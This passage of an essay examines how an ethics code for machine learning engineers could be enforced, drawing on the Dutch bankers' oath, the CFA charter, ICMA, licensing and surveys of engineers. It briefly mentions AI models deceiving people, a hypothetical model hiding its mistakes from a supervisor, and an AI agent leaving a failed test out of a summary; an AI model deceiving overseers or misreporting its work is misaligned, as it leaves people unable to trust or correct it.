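The reasoning in that case is more useful than the penalty for designing a code for machine learning engineers. An employee who follows the bank's internal policy will rarely be guilty of misconduct, but the people responsible for the policy can be held accountable for their part in it. Such a code could likewise distinguish between an engineer who ran the safety tests the company prescribed and the executive who decided to prescribe so few.

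Other attempts to hold senior bankers responsible failed. HRIF.EU, a group that campaigns on human rights in financial regulation, says the foundation dismissed complaints from more than 200 ING customers who objected to higher pay at a bank that had broken money-laundering law. The foundation also rejected the group's own complaints, which accused bank executives of monitoring customers excessively and discriminating against some of them. The group says the national audit office published evidence of excessive monitoring and signs of discrimination in the same week as one of the refusals. HRIF.EU lost these cases and is hardly neutral, but the oath's supporters had this kind of case in mind after the crisis.

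Most of the people in the published rulings seem to have had junior, customer-facing jobs. Some imbalance is natural, because a bank has far more clerks than directors, and a clerk who looks at a neighbour's account leaves an electronic record. But the director could have looked for harder cases, and he seldom did. From 2015 to 2023 he opened 35 investigations on his own initiative, and 14 of those, all about the same conduct at one bank, ended without result. Herregodts and colleagues found that he relied almost entirely on the media for leads.

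### Whether the oath changed banking

Dutch trust in banks had recovered to 59% by 2024, but Herregodts and colleagues could not tell how much of the recovery was due to the disciplinary system. Regulators had also become stricter since the crisis, and banks had changed their internal procedures.

The researchers did find evidence that bankers mostly didn't learn from the rulings. The cases involved conduct that everyone already knew was wrong, and the committee judged it largely by the bank's internal rules. It did not analyse how the bank had let the misconduct happen, so banks rarely changed their procedures after a ruling. Employees at eight banks returned 763 questionnaires and were fairly positive about the system, but they knew little about it and even less about its rulings. The banks had chosen which departments received the questionnaire.

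Legal scholars had objected from the start that bank employees do work that is too varied, and have too little freedom in it, for a disciplinary system modelled on the one for independent professionals. A cashier's work, for example, has little in common with a risk analyst's. Machine learning engineers do more similar work, but they may not have much more freedom to refuse an instruction.

### Why the foundation is giving up

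On 25 September 2026 the foundation ended its agreement with the NVB, effective 1 October 2027. It said the banks were obstructing every improvement, according to Nieuws.nl's *Stichting achter tuchtrecht voor banken stopt* (2026). Some of its judges had already stopped part of their work in April, in protest at an NVB proposal to weaken the rules. The foundation said banks reported almost only simple cases that had already led to dismissal or prosecution, and hardly ever reported managers or current employees. It called the decision to let banks organise their own discipline "unwise".

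The foundation is a party to this dispute, but the evaluation supports much of its account. Two years earlier, the researchers had found that most of the accused had left their banks and that cases about policy were rare.

A spokesman for the NVB replied that banks could write the rules "perfectly well" themselves, and stressed that the foundation had applied them independently (*Banken kunnen tuchtrecht zelf ontwikkelen, vindt NVB*, Nieuws.nl, 2026). This doesn't really answer the complaint, because a completely independent committee may still never see a case about a senior manager if the banks don't report one.

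The foundation asked the finance minister, Eelco Heinen, to create an independent replacement. He declined, saying he first wanted to give a new initiative by the banks a chance (Nieuws.nl, *Heinen komt niet met eigen alternatief voor tuchtrecht banken*, 2026).

HRIF.EU wants the government to abolish the system. It argues that banking is no longer a profession, because the people at the top no longer spend thirty years learning the business. It also cites the central bank's finding that ABN AMRO knowingly kept breaking a ban on bonuses after the regulator told it to stop. If senior bankers will defy a regulator, the group reasons, they won't worry about a disciplinary committee with much weaker powers of investigation. Finally, it argues that the country can't find enough independent judges because everyone in Dutch finance knows everyone else. The group of people who know how to train the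 largest AI models is also small, and many of them have worked for, or own shares in, the companies they would have to judge.

The second argument is a good reason for regulators to deal with companies. It is a weaker reason to abolish discipline for individuals, because a fine on ABN AMRO does not stop the people who made the decision from doing the same thing at another bank.

Few other countries have tried anything similar. Australia has a bankers' oath but no disciplinary body to enforce it, and Belgium introduced discipline for bank employees in 2024.

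### The CFA charter

The CFA Institute binds people in a private industry to a code without relying on a law like the Dutch one. To earn its Chartered Financial Analyst charter, people who work in investment must pass three levels of exams, complete practical modules, have 4,000 hours of relevant work experience and supply at least two references, according to the institute. They must also renew their commitment to its code of ethics every year.

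Employers presumably value the charter mainly because it is hard to get. The experience requirement alone takes about two years of full-time work, and a company can treat the exams as proof that an applicant knows the subject without considering the code. But no one can hold the charter without being bound by the code. Someone who breaks it can lose a credential that took years to earn, which is far worse than losing membership of a computing society that anyone can join for a fee.

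The CFA Institute's code covers how members treat clients, employers and securities markets. Under its *Member and Candidate Sanctions*, the institute can suspend or revoke membership and the right to use the CFA title. It can also suspend or ban candidates from the exam programme, so it can enforce the code before they qualify.

The CFA Institute publishes the names of people under public sanctions, including those who permanently resign during an investigation, so a member can't avoid the embarrassment by leaving quietly. The institute's *Industry-Related Sanctions* lists censures and resignations for only one year, whereas ICMA's public censures never expire. Suspensions stay on the list for as long as they last or for one year, whichever is longer. A firm that consults only this list could hire someone two years after a censure without learning of it.

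The licensing exam for software engineers tested technical knowledge too, but employers didn't ask for it. If AI developers came to rely on a certificate when hiring engineers, its holders could be required to follow an ethics code. Employers would be less likely to rely on a certificate in ethics alone, because it wouldn't show whether an applicant could train a model.

### City managers in Slovakia and Romania

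ICMA's model has also spread to city managers abroad. Fred Fisher, who wrote the UN-Habitat guide, first helped the Association of City Managers in the Slovak Republic adopt a code of ethics. He then brought ICMA together with Partners Romania, a foundation for local development, to prepare material for the wider region. ICMA's ethics adviser and deputy executive director supplied the history of ICMA's code.

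In Romania, the project seems to have covered more than city managers. Experts reviewed the draft in Bucharest in May 2002, and the Romanian reviewers included one official each from the associations of municipal economic directors and urban planners. Other reviewers came from Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. The project largely exported a method for writing and managing a code, which any local government profession could use.

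The guide is meant to help each association write its own code instead of copying ICMA's. It includes ICMA's code and enforcement rules as annexes, but its middle part is a workbook that takes an association through its own decisions. Its stated aim is for associations to develop codes "by, with, and through the active engagement of their members", and the codes should fit the profession's needs. The Slovak code was also meant to suit the association's members and the communities they served.

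ICMA's code shows why this is good advice. Tenet 10 protects a manager's control over staff only as far as the local charter or state law grants it, so in a country with different laws the same tenet could protect much more or almost nothing. The rule that a manager should normally stay for two years assumes that other cities are trying to hire that manager. Members who voted for a borrowed rule without debating it might also be less willing to punish a colleague for breaking it.

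UN-Habitat's foreword calls the Slovak venture a success but doesn't mention any complaint, hearing or sanction under the code, so the success may have been only that the association adopted it. Even ICMA took decades to enforce its code openly, and a new association in a small country would have had fewer members to act as judges and fewer employers who had heard of it.

### Who made the codes matter

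Each of these codes depended on employers, who had different reasons to care about it. Investment firms wanted people who had passed the exams. American councils gradually became familiar with the ICMA code, though few required their staff to sign it. Dutch banks asked for a law requiring them to join, and joined because of it.

The state therefore doesn't always have to compel membership. The CFA Institute enforces its code without a law requiring people to join, and Dutch insurers have a disciplinary system based on membership of their association, even though the government dropped its plan to require one. But compulsion in Dutch banking meant that employees could not escape the code by declining to join, as people can with ICMA and the CFA Institute.

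The law required an independent body to judge the cases, but it left the banks as the main source of them and could not make a bank want to report its own managers. Membership was never the weak point of the Dutch system. The foundation had some 69,000 people under oath in 2022, but the committee made only 24 rulings that year.

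## What an ethics body for machine learning engineers would have to enforce

The Dutch bankers' disciplinary committee could ban people from the industry but spent much of its time on simple offences such as copying signatures. An ethics body for machine learning engineers would probably also punish whatever offences it could prove. The body's founders should therefore ask, before adopting each rule, what evidence would show that someone had broken it.

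### Rules a panel could apply

The candidate rules in this table run roughly from the easiest to prove to the hardest.

| Candidate rule | What a panel would have to find | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Don't falsify or hide a test result | The report differs from the test log, and the engineer knew it | Test logs and saved versions of the report |
| Don't mislead an evaluator | The engineer knowingly told the evaluator something false, or held back something the evaluator had asked for | Correspondence and the evaluator's notes |
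| Don't conceal a known hazard | The engineer knew about a serious flaw and didn't tell the people responsible | Messages, bug reports and experiment records |
| Don't retaliate against a colleague who raises a concern | The colleague suffered because of the concern and not for some other reason | Personnel files and witnesses |
| Refuse unsafe work | The work was unsafe by a standard the engineer should have known | Mostly expert opinion |
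| Put the public's safety first | The engineer weighed competing interests wrongly | No obvious record |

The rule against falsifying or hiding test results is the best place to begin. Tests on a model leave computer records, so a panel with access to them could compare them with the reported results without deciding whether the model was dangerous. The panel would still have to show that the engineer knew about any difference, because people also leave out results by mistake.

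An evaluator tests a model independently of the team that built it, either inside the company or at an outside organisation. Lying to an evaluator is much like lying to an auditor. The evaluator can usually report what the engineer said and has a reason to complain.

Concealment of a known hazard is harder to prove. Models often behave oddly in ways that turn out to be harmless, so an accused engineer could plausibly say that the flaw hadn't looked serious. ICMA dealt with a similar difficulty in Tenet 7 by writing guidelines about specific acts. A guideline could require engineers to report in writing any test result that crosses a limit their company has set. The panel would then mainly have to check whether the report existed.

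Whether an act is retaliation depends on its motive, and a manager who sidelines a critic can nearly always give another reason. A pattern of behaviour is easier to establish than the motive for a single decision. ICMA (2022) publicly censured Navdeep Gill, the former county executive of Sacramento County, California, whose employees feared retaliation if they disagreed with him. He had also made derogatory comments about employees and board members, which presumably gave witnesses specific remarks to describe.

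These four rules cover conduct that ICMA already punishes in other forms. For example, the manager who took a severance package while hiding his credit card debts kept a fact from the people making the decision, and an engineer who hides a hazard before a release would be doing the same. In a North Carolina purchasing case, a member had goods sent to his home instead of the town offices, and ICMA relied on documents that a fact-finding committee had obtained.

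ICMA's cases would not help a panel enforce a duty to refuse unsafe work, because they are rarely about how well a manager did the job. Two competent engineers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether it is safe to continue training a model. A panel that judged them afterwards would know how the model turned out, which neither engineer knew at the time.

The body could instead require engineers who believe their work is unsafe to say so in writing to a named person. A panel could check whether an engineer sent the objection, and the engineer wouldn't have to be right about the danger. This is a much smaller demand than whistleblowing, but it would address valid concerns that nobody raises.

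The code could also make refusing unsafe work a right instead of a duty. The body would then have to decide only whether the engineer honestly and reasonably believed the work was unsafe, and it could tell the employer what it found. IEEE did something similar for Salvador Castro when it had a medical engineer assess his account of a defective incubator.

Even if everyone obeyed the provable rules, a company could release a dangerous model. Its engineers could report the failed tests accurately, and its executives could read the report and release the model anyway. Honesty rules make it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about the failures, but don't define how much risk is acceptable.

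### Whom the engineer would serve

ICMA's Tenets 5 and 6 can't simply be copied. If the drafters replaced "elected officials" with "company executives", engineers would have to give executives facts and technical advice and then carry out whatever the executives decided, because Tenet 6 makes members "responsible for implementing those decisions" (ICMA, 2025). An engineer who refused to deploy a model with a known flaw would be breaking the code, which is nearly the opposite of what Sharma wants from a profession.

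Tenet 6 is reasonable in a city because the council answers to voters. Company executives answer to directors and shareholders, and many of the people a model could harm are neither. Tenet 5 is more useful because its duty to give decision-makers the facts fits with a rule against hiding test results.

An engineer's code could name several parties in place of the council and the community. The employer is the simplest choice, but a duty to obey the employer would add little to an employment contract. Users are the closest equivalent to a doctor's patients, but models can also harm people who never use them. A duty to users would not have protected Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents worked together against it.

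Engineers in older fields say their first duty is to the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association, wants the whole technical team on an AI system that affects public safety to put "the public's safety, health, and welfare" first. It also wants the people who design, develop or oversee such systems to meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers.

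The public is probably the right choice, but it is too broad to settle a complaint. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital protect its records and help a criminal steal them. An engineer who works on it and a colleague who refuses to could both sincerely claim to be serving the public.

ICMA gives its members a broad duty to serve the whole community and, as one way of doing so, the specific task of telling the council whom a decision is likely to harm. An engineer's code could likewise put public safety first and then require honesty towards the people who rely on the engineer's work, including executives deciding on a release, outside evaluators, and colleagues who build on the results.

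Naming the public wouldn't end conflicts with employers. According to the American Planning Association's *Reports on Ethics Case Activity and Requests*, the association's staff wrote a blog post in 2025 about planners whose managers direct them to take positions that could violate their code. Such a planner can at least show the manager the published code.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

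At least 84 initiatives had published principles for ethical AI by 2019, and many of these principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that they might have little effect, and gave four reasons why an approach that helped medicine might fail in AI. Each is also a reason to doubt an ethics code for engineers.

Doctors broadly share the aim of promoting their patients' health, and the law gives them duties towards those patients. People who build AI for private companies have no equivalent of a patient, and their managers press them to put the company's interests first. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals also have to watch their budgets, but argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients' interests to save money.

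City managers have enforced a code for decades, although they, like machine learning engineers, have no equivalent of a doctor's patient, whose interests come first. Cutting a bus route, for example, may help taxpayers and hurt passengers. People can agree not to lie to an organisation even if they disagree about what it should do. The comparison with engineers only partly holds, because city managers work for public bodies, where Mittelstadt thinks a commitment to the public may be built into the institution. The Dutch bankers' code is a better example because it comes from private industry, although bank employees usually have identifiable clients and engineers who train models often don't.

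Medicine developed many of its norms after abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and American research rules in the 1970s followed abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt wrote that AI had not had comparable moments, when people recognised their obligations and turned them into specific duties. The incidents of 2026 could become such a moment, but so far they have led to calls for a profession and no agreed duties.

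Medicine's history is also mildly encouraging for a young field. Mittelstadt notes that the American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, focused on professional conduct. Respect for patients' autonomy became important much later. Engineers could start with honesty about test results and add harder duties as they gained experience with cases.

Mittelstadt also objects that people who build AI come from many disciplines and work in every kind of industry, so treating them as one occupation is too simple. This is a good argument against a single code for everyone who uses machine learning, but a weaker one against a code for those who train and test the largest models, because they do more similar work at a few companies.

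Nearly everyone approves of fairness and dignity, but people mean different things by them, and they may not discover the disagreement until someone tries to design a system. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and institutional policies to help with such questions. By 2019, comparable methods for AI had mostly been tried in universities, where researchers were under less commercial pressure to ignore them.

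Companies now test models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed further incidents of deception by its models, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). Tests and incident reports give engineers specific findings to be honest about. However, each company still largely chooses its own tests and decides what counts as a failure, and a test for deception doesn't settle what fairness requires.

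A negligent doctor can lose a licence, and an injured patient can sue for malpractice. Mittelstadt found few equivalent forms of accountability in AI. This has probably changed least for individual engineers, who still don't need a licence.

Corrêa and colleagues accept the comparison and conclude that governments should regulate both the industry and the people who work in it. They ask "on whom" anyone could impose standards while software development remains an unregulated occupation. They also cite interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups, where one interviewee answered a question about accountability with "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule". A professional code is supposed to make that answer unacceptable, though three startups can't represent the industry.

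ICMA enforces its code without licensing, though its sanctions often do members little harm. Mittelstadt's argument is convincing against a code of broad principles but less so against a short list of honesty rules. He also writes that when an AI system goes wrong, people can rarely trace the problem to one team member or one action, which would be a difficulty for any ethics body.

### An invented case: the missing safety test

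Suppose an engineer at an AI developer prepares the report that executives will read before deciding whether to release a model. The model has passed 39 safety tests and failed one, which measures whether it hides its mistakes from a supervisor. The engineer deletes the failed test so that the report shows the model passing all 39, and a colleague notices. This would be about as easy a case as an ethics body could get, because the conduct is plainly dishonest and the company probably has a computer record of it.

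Under procedures like ICMA's, the colleague could file a complaint because they have first-hand knowledge. But they would have to attach documents, and the obvious ones, the test log and the two versions of the report, belong to the company. Copying them could get the colleague fired and lead to a lawsuit over trade secrets.

The confidentiality rule in Tenet 12 of ICMA's code would make this problem worse, because its exception for public records would be of little use at a private company. If engineers copied the tenet word for word, it might be easier to find the colleague who supplied the evidence in violation of the code than the engineer who deleted the test.

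ICMA (2022) publicly censured Patrick Davidson, the former city administrator of Gillette, Wyoming, because after leaving the job he sent the council more than three years of text messages between himself and the then mayor. The case had nothing to do with public safety, but it shows that ICMA has punished disclosure, so an engineer's code would need an explicit exception for giving evidence to the ethics body.

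Even former employees may not be free to complain. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. But former employees generally still have to keep a company's technical information secret. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures to public authorities, but a private ethics body is not a public authority.

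If the complaint got through, the accused engineer would have 30 days to reply. They might say that the test was faulty, that a manager told them to remove it, or that someone else edited the table. The engineer would need company records to prove any of these claims, and the company could refuse to release them. An ethics body that punished engineers who couldn't get the evidence to defend themselves would soon lose its members' trust.

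The body could then appoint fact-finders. ICMA's fact-finders rely on documents "in the public domain", but the most important documents in this case are private. The colleague and the manager could refuse interviews, or the company's lawyers could advise them to say nothing.

The records might be better than those ICMA usually sees. Many report-writing systems store each version and the account that changed it, so an examiner could find out who deleted the test and when. The records would help less if the whole team shared the work. One engineer might have labelled the test unreliable, another left it out of a summary, and a manager approved the final draft without asking why the number of tests had changed. Each could honestly say that they didn't make the decision alone.

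The panel would also need people who can tell whether the test was faulty. Most of them work for the accused engineer's employer or its rivals, and many own shares in one or the other. ICMA bars anyone whose participation would create even the appearance of a conflict of interest. A manager from another city can usually meet that standard, but a rival company's safety engineer probably couldn't. The employer would also object to showing a competitor how it tests its models.

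Retired engineers, academics and government testers would have fewer conflicts of interest, though a retired engineer's knowledge could be out of date within a year or two. A mixed panel could work if it judged only the engineer's honesty and consulted an independent specialist about the test.

Under ICMA's rules, the committee can dismiss a case when it doesn't have enough facts. This case would probably be dismissed even though the engineer broke a clear rule, because no one could prove the violation without the company's help.

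The company could help without publishing its secrets by agreeing in advance to let an independent examiner read the records on its premises. The examiner would then answer a few questions, such as whether the model failed the test and who removed the result. The Dutch bankers' committee can use an accountant in a similar way.

Companies sometimes show sensitive material to outsiders. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An ethics body might likewise see evidence it could not publish. That would matter less for a simple finding of dishonesty, because a statement such as "this engineer removed a failed safety test from a release report" reveals almost nothing about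 how to build a model.

### Who answers for an AI agent's work

The case changes if the engineer asked an AI agent to summarize the test results, the agent left out the failure, and the engineer signed the summary without noticing. The engineer didn't lie, and even if the agent did, an ethics body can't censure it.

Engineers already delegate a great deal of work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed a larger share of delegated research tasks without human intervention in October than in March. The share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Some of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from more capable models.

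How much agents do matters more for responsibility than how often they succeed. The Rundown AI reported that each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) every day. For more than two-thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. No one can read everything four agents do while also doing their own work.

Other companies are moving in the same direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots that wrote short pieces of code for people to copy gave way to agents that could write whole files. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

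Licensed engineers have an older rule, called responsible charge, under which a named and qualified person directs work done by others and answers for it. A structural engineer may let junior staff and software do the calculations, but has to supervise them closely enough to take responsibility for the finished drawings. Signing drawings after barely looking at them is itself misconduct.

The same principle could apply to AI agents. An engineer who gives an agent a task, or approves the result, would be responsible for the work as if a junior colleague had done it. ACM similarly held a professor responsible for students' AI-generated references.

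A signature is worth something only if the person signing understands the work. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey that found coding agents had sped up coding and moved the main bottleneck to understanding, debugging and maintaining the code. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for finding the causes of software failures, so it had an interest in that result. The result is still plausible, and an engineer who can't follow an agent's code can't fully vouch for it.

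The ethics code should therefore define what a signature means. For a release report, it could mean that the engineer compared every result with the original test log. That is manageable even if agents wrote all the software behind the tests. A panel could then ask whether the engineer made the comparison, and the company's access records might show whether they opened the log. For a large codebase, the signature might mean only that the engineer chose suitable checks, read the results and listed the parts that no human had reviewed.

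An ethics body shouldn't punish engineers who checked their work carefully and still missed something. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from a set of AI-generated mathematical results a day after releasing the set, because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. A good professional withdraws work promptly after finding a mistake. A code that treated every error as misconduct would encourage people to hide them.

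An ethics body will often be able to identify the person who approved an agent's work. In one example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. The engineer who said yes would be in responsible charge. But if that engineer has to approve a hundred such requests in a morning, much of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload.

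### Whether to punish the engineer or the company

Mittelstadt warns that professional codes direct attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical companies and business models. Employers decide how many people test a model, how long they have and what happens to those who report problems. If a company gives a safety team three days for a month's work, disciplining an engineer who cut corners will not give the next engineer more time.

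Dutch banking supports this objection, since discipline there seems to have reached mostly junior staff. An ethics body for engineers could easily become a way for AI developers to blame employees for executives' decisions. That would be worse than having no ethics body, because the public would believe that someone had dealt with the problem.

A fine or an order to stop a release has to target the company, and a professional association can impose neither. But one way to tie a company's actions to individuals is to require named people to sign important statements. Before a release, the head of testing could sign a statement that the test report includes every required test and every failure. The executive who approves the release could sign another, confirming that they had read the report and accepted the remaining risks.

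In the invented case, the head of testing would have a strong reason to ask why 40 tests had become 39. If the report was honest and the executive released the model anyway, the engineers would have done their duty and the executive would be responsible for the decision. The reprimands in the ING pay case rested on similar reasoning. Having a named person sign the report also reduces the problem of shared authorship, since a panel can ask what the signer did to check it even if the panel never learns who deleted the test.

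In 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A late design change had doubled the load on some connections. Several companies had worked on the building, and the engineers disputed who was responsible for checking those connections. Missouri still revoked the licences of the project engineer and the head of the engineering firm, who had put his seal on the structural drawings. An ethics body without licensing power could not revoke licences, but it could decide who answers for the work in the same way.

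The head of testing, who signs, would need the authority to see all the results and demand more time, and would need protection from being fired for refusing to sign. Otherwise, signing would only make them the person to blame if something went wrong. The code would also have to cover the executive who accepts the risk, or the ethics body could discipline only the person who reported it.

If an engineer refuses to sign, the company could find someone more willing. The code could make this harder by requiring the new signer to ask the engineer who refused, in writing, for their reasons and to keep the answer with the release report. A panel could then check whether the new signer had asked and whether they knew about the failed test when they signed.

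## Whether engineers and AI developers would join

An engineer who refuses to do something unethical may lose their job without preventing it, because the company can give the work to someone else. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) argues that this may be why many ethical guidelines for AI have had little effect.

Strümke and her colleagues call the engineer's position a social dilemma. Society would do best if every engineer refused unethical work, but each one has too much to lose by refusing. The company wants to make a profit and survive. The engineer wants AI to be ethical but cares more about staying employed. In their example, engineers find that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing it would make it perform worse. They tell management, which ignores them or threatens to replace them. Strümke and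 her colleagues based the example on engineers who had asked them at conferences whether to risk their jobs. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits what Vlasceanu and Collins heard in their interviews.

Hiring ethicists to work alongside the engineers doesn't solve the problem, because the ethicists are employees too. Strümke and colleagues propose holding everyone who could take over the work to the same code, so that the company gains nothing by firing the person who refused. They therefore want a compulsory, revocable licence for anyone who develops medium-risk or high-risk AI systems, with national registers. They take medicine as their model but accept that its codes don't protect doctors completely.

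Companies have a similar dilemma, since one that slows down for ethical reasons may lose to a rival that doesn't. Strümke and her colleagues think that solving the engineers' dilemma would also solve this one, because a company can't gain from unethical work if no engineer will do it. But a few willing engineers could be enough to let a company gain from such work.

### How nearly everyone would have to join

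Suppose ten engineers could take over the work, and each independently has a 50% chance of accepting. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so the company will almost certainly find someone.

A code would help by turning some of the ten into members. A generous assumption is that members always refuse and non-members still accept half the time.

| Share of engineers who are members | Chance that a given replacement accepts | Chance that at least one of ten accepts |
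|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 65% |
| 96% | 0.02 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.005 | 5% |

Four in five engineers would be a very high membership rate for a voluntary association. ICMA is more than a century old, and its members probably still run fewer than four in five of the municipalities with council-manager government. If four in five engineers joined, the company would still find a replacement about two times in three. Membership would have to reach 96% to bring its chances below one in five. If every engineer joined but one in fifty broke the rule and accepted the work, the company would still succeed 18% of the time.

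These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many people can do the work. If only three specialists could replace the engineer, 80% membership would cut the company's chance of finding a replacement to 27%. If a hundred could, the company would find one 87% of the time even with 96% membership.

It also matters whether engineers refuse alone or together. Suppose five people with different specialities all refuse, and the company has ten possible replacements for each. At 80% membership, it would fill all five posts only about 12% of the time. But engineers talk to one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. A few public refusals might shame the next candidate into refusing, or lead the company to offer that candidate much more money.

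Refusals can also delay a project. If each candidate has a 10% chance of accepting, the company has to ask ten people on average, and it may take weeks to recruit each one and explain the work. The project can become unattractive long before the company runs out of candidates. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says that employees had never had very direct leverage, but had pointed out problems and made controversial projects too costly to continue. A code could do the same with far fewer members than it would need to stop a project outright.

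A foreign competitor can do the same work with engineers who aren't bound by the code. An engineer who refuses work because of the code may also be replaced by an AI agent, since agents already complete a growing share of research tasks. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that some DeepMind staff want to form a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

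### The engineers' labour market

City managers usually need another council to hire them for their next job, and many councils know the ICMA code. Machine learning engineers at AI developers work for a few very large employers and have no comparable reason to care about a professional body's opinion. BCS's *Living with AI and emerging technologies* recommends that employers consider professional status when they hire and promote people, which suggests that many don't do so now.

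It is harder to say how easily these engineers could find other work. Steinhorn's sources thought the researchers in DeepMind's London office were unusually difficult to replace. She writes that the company worries about losing staff and has had no layoffs in years. Her sources support the union and have a reason to emphasise their own importance. But current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs across the industry, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. Both accounts could be right if only a small group of researchers is very hard to replace.

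This makes it hard for an ethics body to recruit members. The engineers who are hardest to replace would make it powerful, but they can already refuse work without its help. Its protection matters most to engineers who are easy to replace, but a company loses little when they refuse. Scarcity also weakens sanctions. Safety Harbor's council rehired its former manager even though he had interfered in the recruitment, and a company competing for one of a few dozen specialists might be just as forgiving.

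High pay could make engineers either more or less willing to accept an enforced code. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which financial insecurity limited how far lower-income software practitioners pursued ethical concerns. An engineer with large savings should find it easier to object or resign. But unlike city managers, many engineers also own shares in their employer, so they may lose money if they help delay a profitable release.

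Well-paid technology workers have also tended not to organise. According to Steinhorn, 3.7% of American workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to unions, compared with 10% in other industries, partly because of good pay and stock options. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* describes Silicon Valley's white-collar staff as largely detached from organised labour, though AI and immigration enforcement are giving some of them new reasons to join. An ethics body would give them less reason to join than a union does, because it would mostly impose obligations rather than offer better pay and conditions.

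The small number of employers is the one feature of this market that could make a code stronger than ICMA's. If five or six companies checked the same register before hiring, an engineer found to have seriously violated the code would have few places left to work on the most advanced AI, whereas a censured city manager can apply to hundreds of councils. But the companies would have to want such a register, and an agreement among competitors about whom to hire would raise antitrust questions.

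### What engineers say in surveys

BCS sent its survey to all its UK members in August 2023, and 1,304 answered. Of these, 81% thought it important for technologists to show their ethical credentials through recognised professional standards, and 5% thought it unimportant. When considering working with an organisation, 90% cared about its reputation for using AI and other new technologies ethically.

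This is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone who answered had already joined a body with a code of conduct, and such people are probably more likely than others to favor joining. They may also want a credential without wanting a panel that can take it away.

The BCS survey is more useful on what happens to people who object. About 19% of respondents had faced an ethical challenge at work in the previous year. Asked how their employers had helped, 41% of those who answered said they had received no support. Of those who received no support, 13% had left their roles or faced threats of dismissal or disciplinary action. That would be about 13 people if only those who had faced a challenge answered the question. Tech Monitor applied the 13% to a much larger group, which made retaliation look more common than BCS had found.

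Researchers disagree about which dangers matter most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 4,260 people who had published AI papers. Asked in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse and 8.8% misinformation. Only 3% named existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and another 4% named alignment and control. Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

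Of these researchers, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so their answers can't be taken as the views of staff at AI developers. They also answered two years before the incidents of 2026. One current DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worried more about existential risk than about military contracts, whereas military work prompted much of the union campaign in London.

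Disagreement on this scale would make it hard to recruit members to a code that named particular projects as wrong. An engineer worried about autonomous weapons and one worried about losing control of AI might never agree on a list of wrong projects, but both could probably accept a rule against hiding a failed test. O'Donovan and colleagues also mention a Pew Research Center survey in which both AI experts and the public wanted more regulation. That is mildly encouraging, though people who support regulating the industry may be less willing to have their own work investigated.

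### Letters and unions

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over risks, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. An ethics body could be that organisation. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that even signing felt risky to them.

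AI employees seem to have felt much safer signing public statements by July 2026. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on a statement from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171 signatories. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI research.

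The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Employees are unlikely to be punished for signing something their boss has signed. Signing also didn't commit anyone to change how they worked.

Other staff have spoken only anonymously. Some insiders in Mills's report wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew what a release could involve feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. People who won't give their names to a journalist might welcome a confidential adviser, but they may be much less willing to sign a complaint against a colleague.

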